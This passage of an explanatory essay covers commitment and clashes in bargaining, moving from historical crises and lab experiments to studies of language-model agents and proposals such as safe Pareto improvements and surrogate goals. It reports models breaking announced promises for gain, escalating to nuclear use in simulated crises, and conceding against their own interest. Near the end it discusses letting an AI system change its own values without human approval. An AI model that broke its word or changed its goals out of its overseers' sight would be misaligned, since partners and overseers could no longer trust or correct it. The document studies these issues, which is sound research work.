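Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first caused the war by itself, since the same powers had lived in peace with the same military technology. Leaders worried little about this advantage until late in the crisis, and still saw political drawbacks to attacking first. But because they believed in it, fewer settlements were safe for both sides, and a few steps meant as signals were enough to commit them to war. On this reading, the mobilisation plans turned a diplomatic failure into a general war very quickly, but they did not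 create the incompatible positions.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy publicly demanded their removal and imposed a naval blockade. On 27 October, Soviet leader Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey in return. Both men preferred almost any settlement to nuclear war, so the situation had the basic structure of Chicken.

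It also had the risk of accidents that Schelling describes. That same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to retaliate.

That evening, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, but that this could not be part of any public agreement. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. In public, the United States promised only not to invade the island.

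In the example with rising audience costs, after six weeks there was no public compromise better than war, because supporters would punish both leaders for retreating. A secret concession avoids that penalty. Kennedy could give up the missiles in Turkey while keeping his public position, and Khrushchev could present the promise not to invade Cuba as what he had wanted all along. Players in Chicken can't concede secretly, because the only way to concede is to swerve in full view.

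Kennedy may have been less firmly committed than he appeared. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, later said that the president had prepared a fallback in which the head of the United Nations would propose trading the missiles openly. If so, Kennedy was willing to accept the political damage of a public retreat, and secrecy reduced that damage but was not essential to the deal.

Because the American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was secret, Khrushchev had to rely on it without an audience to enforce it. He tried to get it in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. The United States removed the missiles the following April.

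## Experiments with people and language models

Chlaß and Miettinen let people in a laboratory make binding commitments before bargaining. Most claimed about half, although in theory someone who can commit this way should claim nearly everything. With experience, the participants hardly ever clashed, and they wasted less money than people who played the same game without commitments.

### Dividing 12 euros

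The participants were 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each pair, a proposer and a responder played a version of the ultimatum game in which they could divide 12 euros only in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds but never met the same partner twice, so they could learn how people usually played but could not build a reputation.

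Chlaß and Miettinen compared three versions of the game, with 96 participants in each. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder named the smallest offer they would accept, but the proposer made an offer without seeing it. With one-sided commitment, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not lower it afterwards. With two-sided commitment, both players named a binding minimum for themselves at the same time. If the two minimums added up to more than 12, no deal was possible.

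Players who care only about money should reach a deal in every version, but on very unequal terms. In the ordinary game, the responder would accept anything, so the proposer takes it all. A responder who can commit should demand 10, which leaves the proposer 2 euros, the same as if the negotiation had failed. The prediction doesn't change when both can commit, because a proposer does better to wait for the responder's minimum and offer exactly that.

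| Who can commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoffs in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Both | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

The estimates come from regressions, which is why the bottom row adds up to slightly more than 12.

No responder committed to 10, although seven proposers tried to keep 10 or more for themselves. When only responders could commit, about 80% of experienced responders asked for 5 or 6, and most of the others asked for more. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone asked for 5 or 6 by the final rounds, including the proposers, who had nothing to gain by committing. Responders asked for slightly less than when only they could commit, so they may have taken some account of the risk of a clash.

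Chlaß and Miettinen report that efficiency reached almost 100% in late rounds with either kind of commitment. A pair earns 12 euros from a deal and 2 from a failure, so the payoffs in the table imply that about a quarter of pairs in the ordinary game still failed to agree at the end. The agreement rate didn't rise with experience in that game, but it rose by about 1.3 percentage points a round with one-sided commitment and by 2.1 points with two-sided commitment. The two-sided increase adds up to roughly 30 points over the session, so clashes were probably fairly common when people first played that game.

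By the end, commitment had raised responders' payoffs by more than 2 euros without making proposers noticeably worse off. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. With one-sided commitment, part of the reason may be that proposers no longer had to guess what responders would accept.

### Why people stopped at half

A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain these results by itself. A responder who can commit is in almost the same position as a proposer in the ordinary game, yet about 80% of experienced proposers in that game tried to keep 7 euros or more. Random mistakes don't explain the results either. If people sometimes made mistakes but avoided those that lose the most money, responders would ask for less than 10, as they did. But in the two-sided game they would still ask for more than proposers, who have less reason to commit, and in the final round the two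 groups' commitments were indistinguishable.

Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity fits better. In their version, a player becomes spiteful towards someone whose choice has ruled out an equal split. Suppose each euro the other player gets bothers a spiteful player as much as losing two thirds of a euro. If a responder commits to 7, the proposer can accept and keep 5, but this feels like only 5 − 4.67 = 0.33. Refusing feels better, since it gives the proposer 2 and the responder nothing. A commitment to 6 provokes no spite, so the proposer accepts it.

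In the ordinary game, a responder who is offered 4 also feels spiteful, so accepting feels like 4 − 5.33 = −1.33. Refusing would still give the proposer 2 euros, which feels exactly as bad, so an offer of 4 is just acceptable. Proposers can demand more than responders can because they have 2 euros to fall back on. These figures match the average minimum of about 4 in the ordinary game and the usual commitment of 6. However, two thirds is only a value that fits the data, and nobody measured the participants' spite separately.

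Chlaß and Miettinen's other favoured explanation is a concern for equal opportunities. In the ordinary game, the proposer has a dozen meaningful choices and the responder can only accept or refuse, so the responder may feel entitled to compensation. A commitment narrows that gap by taking options away from the proposer. A questionnaire about moral reasoning, which participants filled in after the bargaining, gives this explanation fairly weak support. Responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights did hold out for more in the ordinary game. But proposers who reasoned this way began by demanding more for themselves, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and this pattern reversed only in the last round.

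### Choosing how firmly to commit

The students in Jena could make only unbreakable commitments. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. A responder who names a minimum of 5 with a penalty of 3 would still do better to accept an offer of 4, which leaves 1 after the penalty, than to refuse and get nothing. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in to those who did.

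Perhaps the others left themselves a way to back down in case the proposer was firm too. To check this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information did not change the responders' commitments. The risk of deadlock therefore doesn't seem to have kept their commitments weak, and people who can bind themselves may give little thought to whether the other side has done the same.

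People can also commit by sending somebody else to bargain, as Schelling suggested. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which either side could benefit from using a delegate, provided the other side could see what the delegate stood to gain. The experiment didn't let both sides commit at once, so it couldn't produce incompatible commitments.

Abreu and Gul's theory predicts that flexible bargainers will pretend to be rigid. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this experimentally in a paper also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. When they introduced bargainers with fixed demands, participants imitated them. The results broadly agreed with the theory, so a few rigid agents may be enough to make other people act rigid too.

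Commitment can also prevent fights when it makes a promise believable. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), participants bargained twice in a game much like Fearon's five-year example, with the rising power making the offers. They fought fewer wars when the rising power could commit itself. Communication, repeated dealings and smaller shifts in power also reduced the number of wars.

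### Small stakes and a shared norm

The typical student in Jena earned 11 euros, and a clash cost the two people involved 10 euros in total. It's hard to say how the results would change if a clash were ruinous. People might make more cautious demands, but they would also be more willing to give way, which would make a firm demand more tempting for the other side.

After each round, the students also saw what their partner had chosen, and they took many rounds to settle on half. States or AI systems in a single serious dispute would have only one attempt, so the early rounds are probably the better comparison for them.

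The players could disagree slightly about what was fair. Splitting the 12 euros equally gives each player 6. But the proposer could argue for 7, leaving the responder 5, because both players would then gain the same amount compared with a failed negotiation. If the proposer insisted on 7 and the responder on 6, they would get no deal over a difference of 1 euro. By the final rounds, proposers had almost entirely stopped claiming 7.

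This is encouraging, since it suggests people can settle on one standard even when another would favour them. However, the two standards were only 1 euro apart, and an equal split is an obvious choice for students at the same university who are dividing cash. A harder test would be the two firms in the earlier example, whose standards differed by a sixth of the prize, or two AI systems that had never learned the same convention.

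The experiment also left out the incentive that makes conflict so likely in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where both sides gain by attempting to commit because either attempt may fail. In the Jena experiment, commitments never failed, and a proposer who expected the responder to commit had good reason to wait.

### Language models that can only talk

Most experiments with language models let agents say they will hold firm but not bind themselves to it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a version of Chicken in which an agent gets 5 for holding firm while the other yields, 3 if both yield, 1 for yielding alone and 0 if neither yields. Pairs of agents played ten rounds, and in some conditions they exchanged messages before each move. The study found that the messages had a stabilising effect, even though they were not binding and could be false.

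Models often don't do what they announce. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often this happened in groups of agents that all used the same model. Two of its games resemble Chicken with more players. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is worthwhile only if it isn't too crowded, and in the Volunteer game, somebody has to do a chore that benefits everyone. The table shows the average share of announcements that agents broke over ten rounds.

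| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Farol | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Volunteer | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |

None of these models was consistently reliable or unreliable. Llama agents kept about 90% of their announcements in one game and almost none in another. GPT agents became less reliable during the Volunteer game, breaking 10% of their announcements in the first round and 33% in the last. Another agent would have little reason to yield to a threat from one of these models, at least until it knew how that model behaved in that game.

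In *When Agents Lie*, a model might break its word because its announcement had been careless. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) ruled this out by assigning the announcements, so that every model faced the same temptations. It found that leading models easily break public promises for their own benefit. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which an agent tells its partner which resources it will take, then takes others without warning. An agent that abandons its positions this easily can get out of a clash, but its partner can't rely on its promises.

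Some models also concede too easily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews studies in which models conceded where a person would have held out, and people could exploit them just by persisting. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept some deals that were worse for it than no deal, although it had all the information it needed to see this. Partners like these make greedy demands profitable, as flexible agents do in the evolutionary models. Training bargaining agents against such partners could therefore make the agents very demanding.

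### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models behaved very differently in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could build a reputation but could not bind itself. Occasionally, a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one.

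Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and 18% of the time once a side had used nuclear weapons. The models often reasoned about commitment and credibility, but they did not always act as they had signaled. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced.

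GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of its games against other models there. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it mostly took mild actions for 18 turns, often milder than it had signalled. Gemini, its opponent, predicted from this pattern that it would launch a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had no way to learn in time that GPT-5.2 would no longer back down.

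Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. The effect of credibility plausibly depends on what each agent expects the other to do, though one game of each kind is weak evidence at best.

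The games are not good evidence that cooperative agents fall into conflict. Every game ended with a winner, and some scenarios included warnings that backing down would cost a leader its allies, or that an opportunity would not come again. The models may have refused to concede because the setting implied that leaders in such a crisis shouldn't. An earlier study that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and also very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. The contrast with the price negotiations also suggests that the setting matters, since models conceded too easily there but not at all in these games. A developer who tested a model only in trade could therefore be badly misled about how it would behave in a crisis.

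### Agents that can bind themselves

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trained AI agents by trial and error in a setting where they can make binding commitments. Each agent first proposes what it will do next. All agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, they must carry it out; otherwise, all of them remain free to act as they like.

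This changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent cannot safely cooperate alone, because each agent can now propose to cooperate knowing that it will be bound only if the other agent is too. The paper proves that mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium. In tests on several games of this kind, the trained agents earned more than agents trained by various other methods, including some that used side payments or a mediator.

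However, the design makes incompatible commitments impossible, because agents can make joint commitments but cannot lock in a demand on their own. If two agents each proposed to take 7 out of 10, either could decline the other's plan, and both would still be free to settle for less. The paper therefore supports the view that AI agents can learn to use joint commitments well, but it does not test how they would use one-sided ones.

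No published experiment appears to have let AI agents make binding one-sided demands and measured how often those demands clash. An experiment could start from Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Two agents would each try to lock in a share of a prize before seeing the other's choice, and each attempt would have a 50% chance of holding. If both always tried for the whole prize, as the model predicts, they would clash 25% of the time. Language models learn from human writing, so they might ask for half and avoid most of these clashes, as the students in Jena eventually did. Running the test once as a price negotiation and once as a military crisis could show whether the language models still asked for half when the setting rewarded toughness.

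## Commitments that can yield without inviting exploitation

Agents can prevent clashes by adding an escape clause to their commitments, so that an agent drops its demand if it conflicts with the other side's. But a partner who knows about the clause can demand more at no risk. If an agent demands 7 out of 10 but will settle for 3 after a clash, its partner can safely demand 7 too. An agent without such a clause is harder to exploit, but it gets 0 whenever it meets another like itself. A good remedy therefore has to save some of the prize when two firm demands conflict, without making it profitable to demand more.

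### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side ends up with less than a fair one would have given it. The agent can do this by accepting unfair offers at random. Suppose it considers 5 fair for the other side, which demands 7 and gets nothing if refused. If the agent accepts with probability p, the other side averages 7p, which is less than 5 when p is below 5/7. So the agent accepts slightly less than 71% of the time, and conflict occurs in about 29% of such cases, rather than in all of them as it would if the agent always refused.

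The table shows the rule applied to other demands. In each row the other side averages just under 5, so it would have done better by asking for 5.

| Other side's demand | Agent accepts just under | Chance of conflict | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 17% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 38% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The rule also works when an unfair deal shrinks the total. Shlomi gives an example in which a fair trade would earn both sides $10, but one side offers a trade that earns it $15 and the other $4. The other side should accept just under two thirds of the time. To calculate that rate, it has to know what the trade is worth to its partner, and Shlomi warns that people can lie about this. If the partner claimed it would earn only $10 from the unfair trade, it would seem to gain nothing over the fair one, and the other side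 would accept every time under the rule.

A comment on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* points out that random refusal still leaves room for cooperation between agents whose ideas of fairness differ slightly. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can bind themselves to a joint plan. They would earn 8 each by always defecting and 12 each by always cooperating. One agent considers 12 each fair, while the other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11. They can settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. The second agent gains nothing from its more demanding standard, since it gets less than the 12 its partner considered fair. The first hasn't exploited the second either, since it gets less than the 11 the second considered fair for it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes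 in which it does not feel exploited.

Like any policy of refusing threats, random refusal deters only agents who learn of it before they commit. Selection can also gradually eliminate the rule, as it did the fair agents in Ellingsen's model. Against a greedy partner, an agent that always yields averages 3, while one that sometimes refuses averages 2.1. In Pei's model of repeated bargaining, where each deal sets the terms for the next, later gains from refusing might make up for the immediate loss.

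The worse a conflict would be, the less often the agent needs to refuse. If a breakdown leaves each side with −97, as in the brinkmanship example, refusing 2% of the time is enough to make a demand for 7 unprofitable. But facing such a demand still carries a 2% chance of disaster, and the refusals lower the agent's average payoff from 3 to about 1.

If the sides can destroy part of the prize, they don't need to leave anything to chance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes two sides that each commit to a share of a pie without seeing the other's choice. If the shares overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves. It also destroys 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of its demand. When both demand 51%, they end up with 47% each. Without this extra punishment,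 a side would risk nothing by demanding more. If it demanded 70%, it would still get 49% from a partner that demanded 51%, and might get the full 70% from one that demanded 30% or less.

Under this method, small overlaps between demands carry a small penalty, but the penalty grows quickly with the overlap. Two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands of 70% leave both with nothing.

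### Commitments that bind only after a delay

The "boomerang" protocol gives agents time to notice a clash before their commitments become final. Its name comes from a version of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back and gives the driver one last chance to catch it. The protocol needs a public register that everyone uses, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body. It works as follows:

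1. An agent publishes a commitment, and the register records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
2. During the delay, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment, and reveals it after the delay ends. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has good reason to keep it secret.
3. The agent that published later can make its decision depend on the earlier agent's decision, but not the other way round.

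Suppose Alice commits to demanding 7, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't seen her commitment. Bob can then submit a decision to cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps it, so she gets 7 and he gets 3, whereas both would have got 0 if their commitments had been binding immediately. If the delay before commitments become final is longer than the time needed to verify one, neither side has to finalise its demand blindly. A further rule lets Bob offer Alice a better arrangement and allow her decision to depend on whether he goes through with it. They can then replace a hasty outcome with one that both prefer.

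The protocol prevents many clashes, but it doesn't stop agents from making high demands. Whoever publishes first can expect the other to give way, so each side has a reason to publish a large demand quickly. The design allows this initial race but is meant to prevent any later ones. Haste does less damage than in an ordinary commitment race because an agent can still cancel.

Other races could still follow, though. Agents might hurry to submit their sealed decisions, because a quick decision suggests that the agent won't cancel. A minimum waiting time would prevent this. An agent might also announce its decision openly and pay a trusted third party to seal and submit it. Bob might even stand firm despite being second, hoping that Alice will back down.

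The most serious problem is that agents could race to commit outside the register, where there is no delay. The protocol works only if commitments are harder to make or less convincing outside the register than on it. Agents that are already good at making ruthless commitments would have little reason to join, so the protocol would probably be easier to set up before anyone has that advantage.

### Programs that read each other

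An agent can make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, instead of waiting to see what the other side has done. Theorists study such commitments in program games, in which each player submits a computer program, the programs read each other's code, and each then chooses an action. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that countries could do something similar by passing climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

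Program games can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both do, they cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting something else. But if the two programs differ by even one character, both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of mathematical proof to build programs that can cooperate even if their code differs. These programs never cooperate with a program that defects against them, so nobody can exploit them.

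Chicken is harder because the players disagree about which agreement their programs should aim for. In an example by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. Suppose each person expects the other's program to ask for its owner's favourite slot but to yield to any program that always insists on its own owner's favourite. Each person's best reply is then to submit a program that always insists, so both do, and both get 0. A program that yields only to programs that always insist is another commitment with an escape clause, and it rewards insistence in the same way.

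### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the demands as they are and makes the clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, the representatives play the game as it stands, but the players can jointly instruct them differently, for example to consider only some of the available strategies or to value the outcomes differently. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they guarantee every player at least as good a result as the default ones. They are "safe" because the players don't have to estimate how their representatives are likely to play.

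Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. In Fearon's example, two states that had each committed to demanding $60 out of $100 would average $30 each by fighting and $50 each from such a lottery. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in which AI systems accept the result of a simulated war, and lists single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

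For this to work, both sides must keep bargaining as if failure still meant a real war. Otherwise, a state that expected $50 from the lottery would reject a peaceful offer of $40, which it would have accepted to avoid a war worth $30 to it.

A surrogate goal protects an agent from threats in a similar way. Suppose a shipping company expects a rival to threaten its ships, so it hands its negotiations to an AI system that treats losing a certain empty barge as slightly worse than losing a ship. If the barge is also easier to sink, the rival does better to threaten the barge. The system makes the same concessions as the company would have, so the rival's bargaining position hardly changes. But if the rival carries out its threat, it sinks an empty barge, which is better for both of them than sinking a ship. The rival must be able to verify that the system has this goal and that the company won't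 overrule it. Otherwise, it will threaten the ships instead.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to program games. They call any change to the players' programs a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever the original programs were. Their renegotiation programs work in four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a default program, which makes whatever demands the agent would have made anyway. It also chooses a rule that replaces wasteful outcomes with better ones.
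2. The combined program checks whether the other side has submitted a renegotiation program too. If not, it follows its default.
3. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
4. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

In the scheduling example, the programs could meet in the third slot if they fail to agree. In the division of 10, two agents that each demand 7 could fall back to 3 each instead of 0, though the other 4 would still be wasted. A fallback of 5 each would waste nothing, but then an agent facing a firm demand for 7 would do better to demand 7 itself than to yield and take 3. With a fallback of 3, it gets 3 either way.

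DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that wants the best result for itself never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its default program, even though it may be wrong about what the other agent will do. The two sides still have to name the same improvement, so the researchers also study programs that announce a set of acceptable outcomes and can adjust that set to the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides.

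The main theorem is that each agent is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. Each side's minimum is the least it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. An agent can safely offer this much because the other side could have got it by conceding completely, so the offer gives the other side no reason to bargain harder.

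This minimum is 3 each only if 7 is the highest possible demand. If either side can demand all 10, the minimum is 0, and the guarantee adds nothing in this example. But if a clash left each side with −5 instead of 0, the guarantee would still help, because both would get 0.

The theorem assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs independently. It also assumes that they are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they accept extra outcomes whenever doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. Like DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, the theorem doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium.

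Agents also cannot count on getting much more than the minimum, even with many rounds of renegotiation. If each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both may make only tiny concessions throughout and end up barely above the minimum.

The 2026 agenda also reports a flaw in the more elaborate program from the 2024 paper. As published, the program offers its fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to those who don't become more aggressive, but according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers still need to confirm formally that this works.

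### Why a softer clash can make everyone worse off

The main objection to safe Pareto improvements is that agents may demand more when a clash costs them less. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The two-type model of rigid and flexible agents illustrates the problem. Suppose every pair of rigid agents that demand 7 now falls back to 3 each:

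| | Column agent flexible | Column agent rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Row agent rigid** | 7, 3 | 3, 3 |

A rigid agent now does better than a flexible one against a flexible partner, and equally well against a rigid partner. If a share x of the population is rigid, rigid agents average 2(1 − x) more than flexible ones, so they spread as long as any flexible agents remain. Eventually everyone is rigid and gets 3, compared with an average of 4.2 before the fallback existed.

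At first, while 40% of agents are rigid, the fallback raises the average from 4.2 to about 4.7. Once more than 63% are rigid, the average is lower than it was without the fallback.

Smaller fallbacks have the same effect to a lesser degree. If two rigid agents get f each, where f is at most 3, the population settles at a rigid share of 2/(5 − f) and an average payoff of 5 − 4/(5 − f).

| Payoff to each side in a clash | Rigid share | Average payoff |
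|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 4.6 |
| 0 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 |

These illustrative figures show that an improvement can be safe for every fixed pair of strategies and still leave a whole population worse off once its strategies change. The result depends on agents meeting many partners while the more successful types spread, so it doesn't mean that softening a clash would be a mistake in a single dispute that could destroy both sides.

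### Taking part only if demands stay the same

In response, the agenda proposes that agents should take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How to make this condition precise is still an open question. One candidate, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, is that an agent demands the same amount whether or not its partner takes part. Agreeing to the improvement then doesn't weaken the partner's bargaining position.

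Participation independence would not prevent the decline in the illustration, because every rigid agent there demands 7 from everybody and so satisfies it. The average falls because the fallback makes rigid agents more common.

DiGiovanni's other candidate, foreknowledge independence, addresses the problem more directly. It requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its partner would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone only because it expects most partners to soften any clash, and would otherwise have demanded 50%, violates this condition even though it satisfies participation independence. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the exact argument for requiring it is less clear.

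A developer could try to satisfy the stricter condition by training its agent in matches where a clash still brings 0, and adding the fallback only afterwards. If every developer did this, the population in the illustration would stay at 40% rigid and keep its higher average of about 4.7. But any one developer would gain by training a more rigid agent. Others would have to detect this and deny that agent the fallback. To detect it, they would need to know how the agent would have turned out under different training, which its code might not reveal.

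Surrogate goals may be easier to check. If a company adopts the surrogate goal first and then lets the new system set all its demands, those demands come from a system that cares about the threatened barge. The other side only has to verify the change of goal and the handover. If the company sets its demands first, it may inflate them because it knows only a barge is at risk.

Refusing to take part with aggressive partners also doesn't stop agents from opting out altogether and demanding more from everyone who has opted in. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents don't expect this to happen. According to the agenda, that assumption is open to challenge because an agent might base its demands on a crude test, such as whether its partner uses these improvements at all.

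### Improvements that leave the incentives unchanged

A fallback of 3 encourages rigidity because it raises the payoff from a clash but not the others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a stricter definition that avoids this. The players replace their game with a new one in which each player's payoff v becomes mv + b, where m is positive and m and b are fixed for that player. Such a change doesn't affect which choice is the best reply to any other, so the players should behave as before. If every outcome is at least as good for both, and some are better, the new game is a safe Pareto improvement. (Both games leave out strategies that no sensible player would use.)

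In one of their examples, each payoff in a game of Chicken becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both have already committed to real actions and payments that depend on what the two of them write. The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally use, which is to concede completely, leaving the first player with 8 and the second with 0. If the first player then pays the second 3, they end up with 5 and 3.

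The players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game. If each expected to win it, neither would accept a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes, which averages only 3. Both could still accept the new game, because each would expect to win that one too.

Improvements of this kind are often unavailable. In the division of 10, every outcome except a clash already shares out the full 10, so nothing is left to raise all the payoffs together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated games with three to nine options per player. Games played on paper without side payments improved on only 9% of them. Adding payments between the players raised this to 46%, but in most of those cases only one player could gain.

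Their most inventive proposal brings in an outside investor. In the division of 10, the two agents could write down their demands and commit to paying the investor the whole prize if the demands clash, so that a clash no longer destroys it. Suppose the investor expects 40% of agents to be rigid, and therefore a clash in 16% of matches. The right to that payment is then worth 1.6. If the investor pays this in advance and the agents share it equally, each gains 0.8 whatever happens. Since rigid and flexible agents gain equally, neither type spreads, and the average rises from 4.2 to 5.

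This avoids the demand-inflation problem, but it works only if money can compensate for anything at stake and the agents can't escape the contract after a clash, when both would like to keep the 10. The investor must also have no influence over the agents' choices, and the agents must not commit to a strategy before the sale. This seems more practical for a commercial dispute than for a war.

The same reasoning can help an outsider who sets the rules. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play, and wants to know when one is a safe choice without predicting how they would play either game.

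### Disagreement over which improvement to use

If several improvements are available, each side may hold out for the one that favours it. Two agents about to fight over a prize might both accept that a lottery would be better, but disagree about the odds. If they fail to agree, they are no worse off than under the default outcome, but that outcome may be the war they were trying to avoid.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this problem arises in their random games. When both players could gain, their favourite improvements differed in about 39% of games without payments and 63% of games with payments, because payments let players shift gains from one to the other. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, which gives representatives different goals, the figure was about 3%. Payments therefore create more opportunities for improvement, but also more disagreement over which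 improvement to choose. Real disputes may be harder to resolve than these games, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each side knows how much the other would gain.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each side announce a set of acceptable outcomes. This guarantees the minimum payoffs without requiring the two sides to agree on a single improvement, but they may still disagree about everything above that minimum. They also need a common rule for picking an outcome from the overlap between their sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side should mind which rule they use, since each can adjust its set to compensate.

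### Choices that rule out improvements

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier choices by people or less capable systems might prevent this. A system might hastily lock in a crude demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. Developers could also cause the problem while trying to make their systems safe. For example, if they forbid a system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems kills everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal even though it might then need one.

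DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when a system cannot consult humans, and considers the added risk minimal. Developers may reasonably be more cautious, because the exception would let a system change its own values when nobody could check its reasons.

DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that waits too long may lose the opportunity, but one that hurries has less time to find out whether adopting a surrogate goal would raise its partners' demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore warns that efforts to discourage hasty commitments might also delay useful ones.

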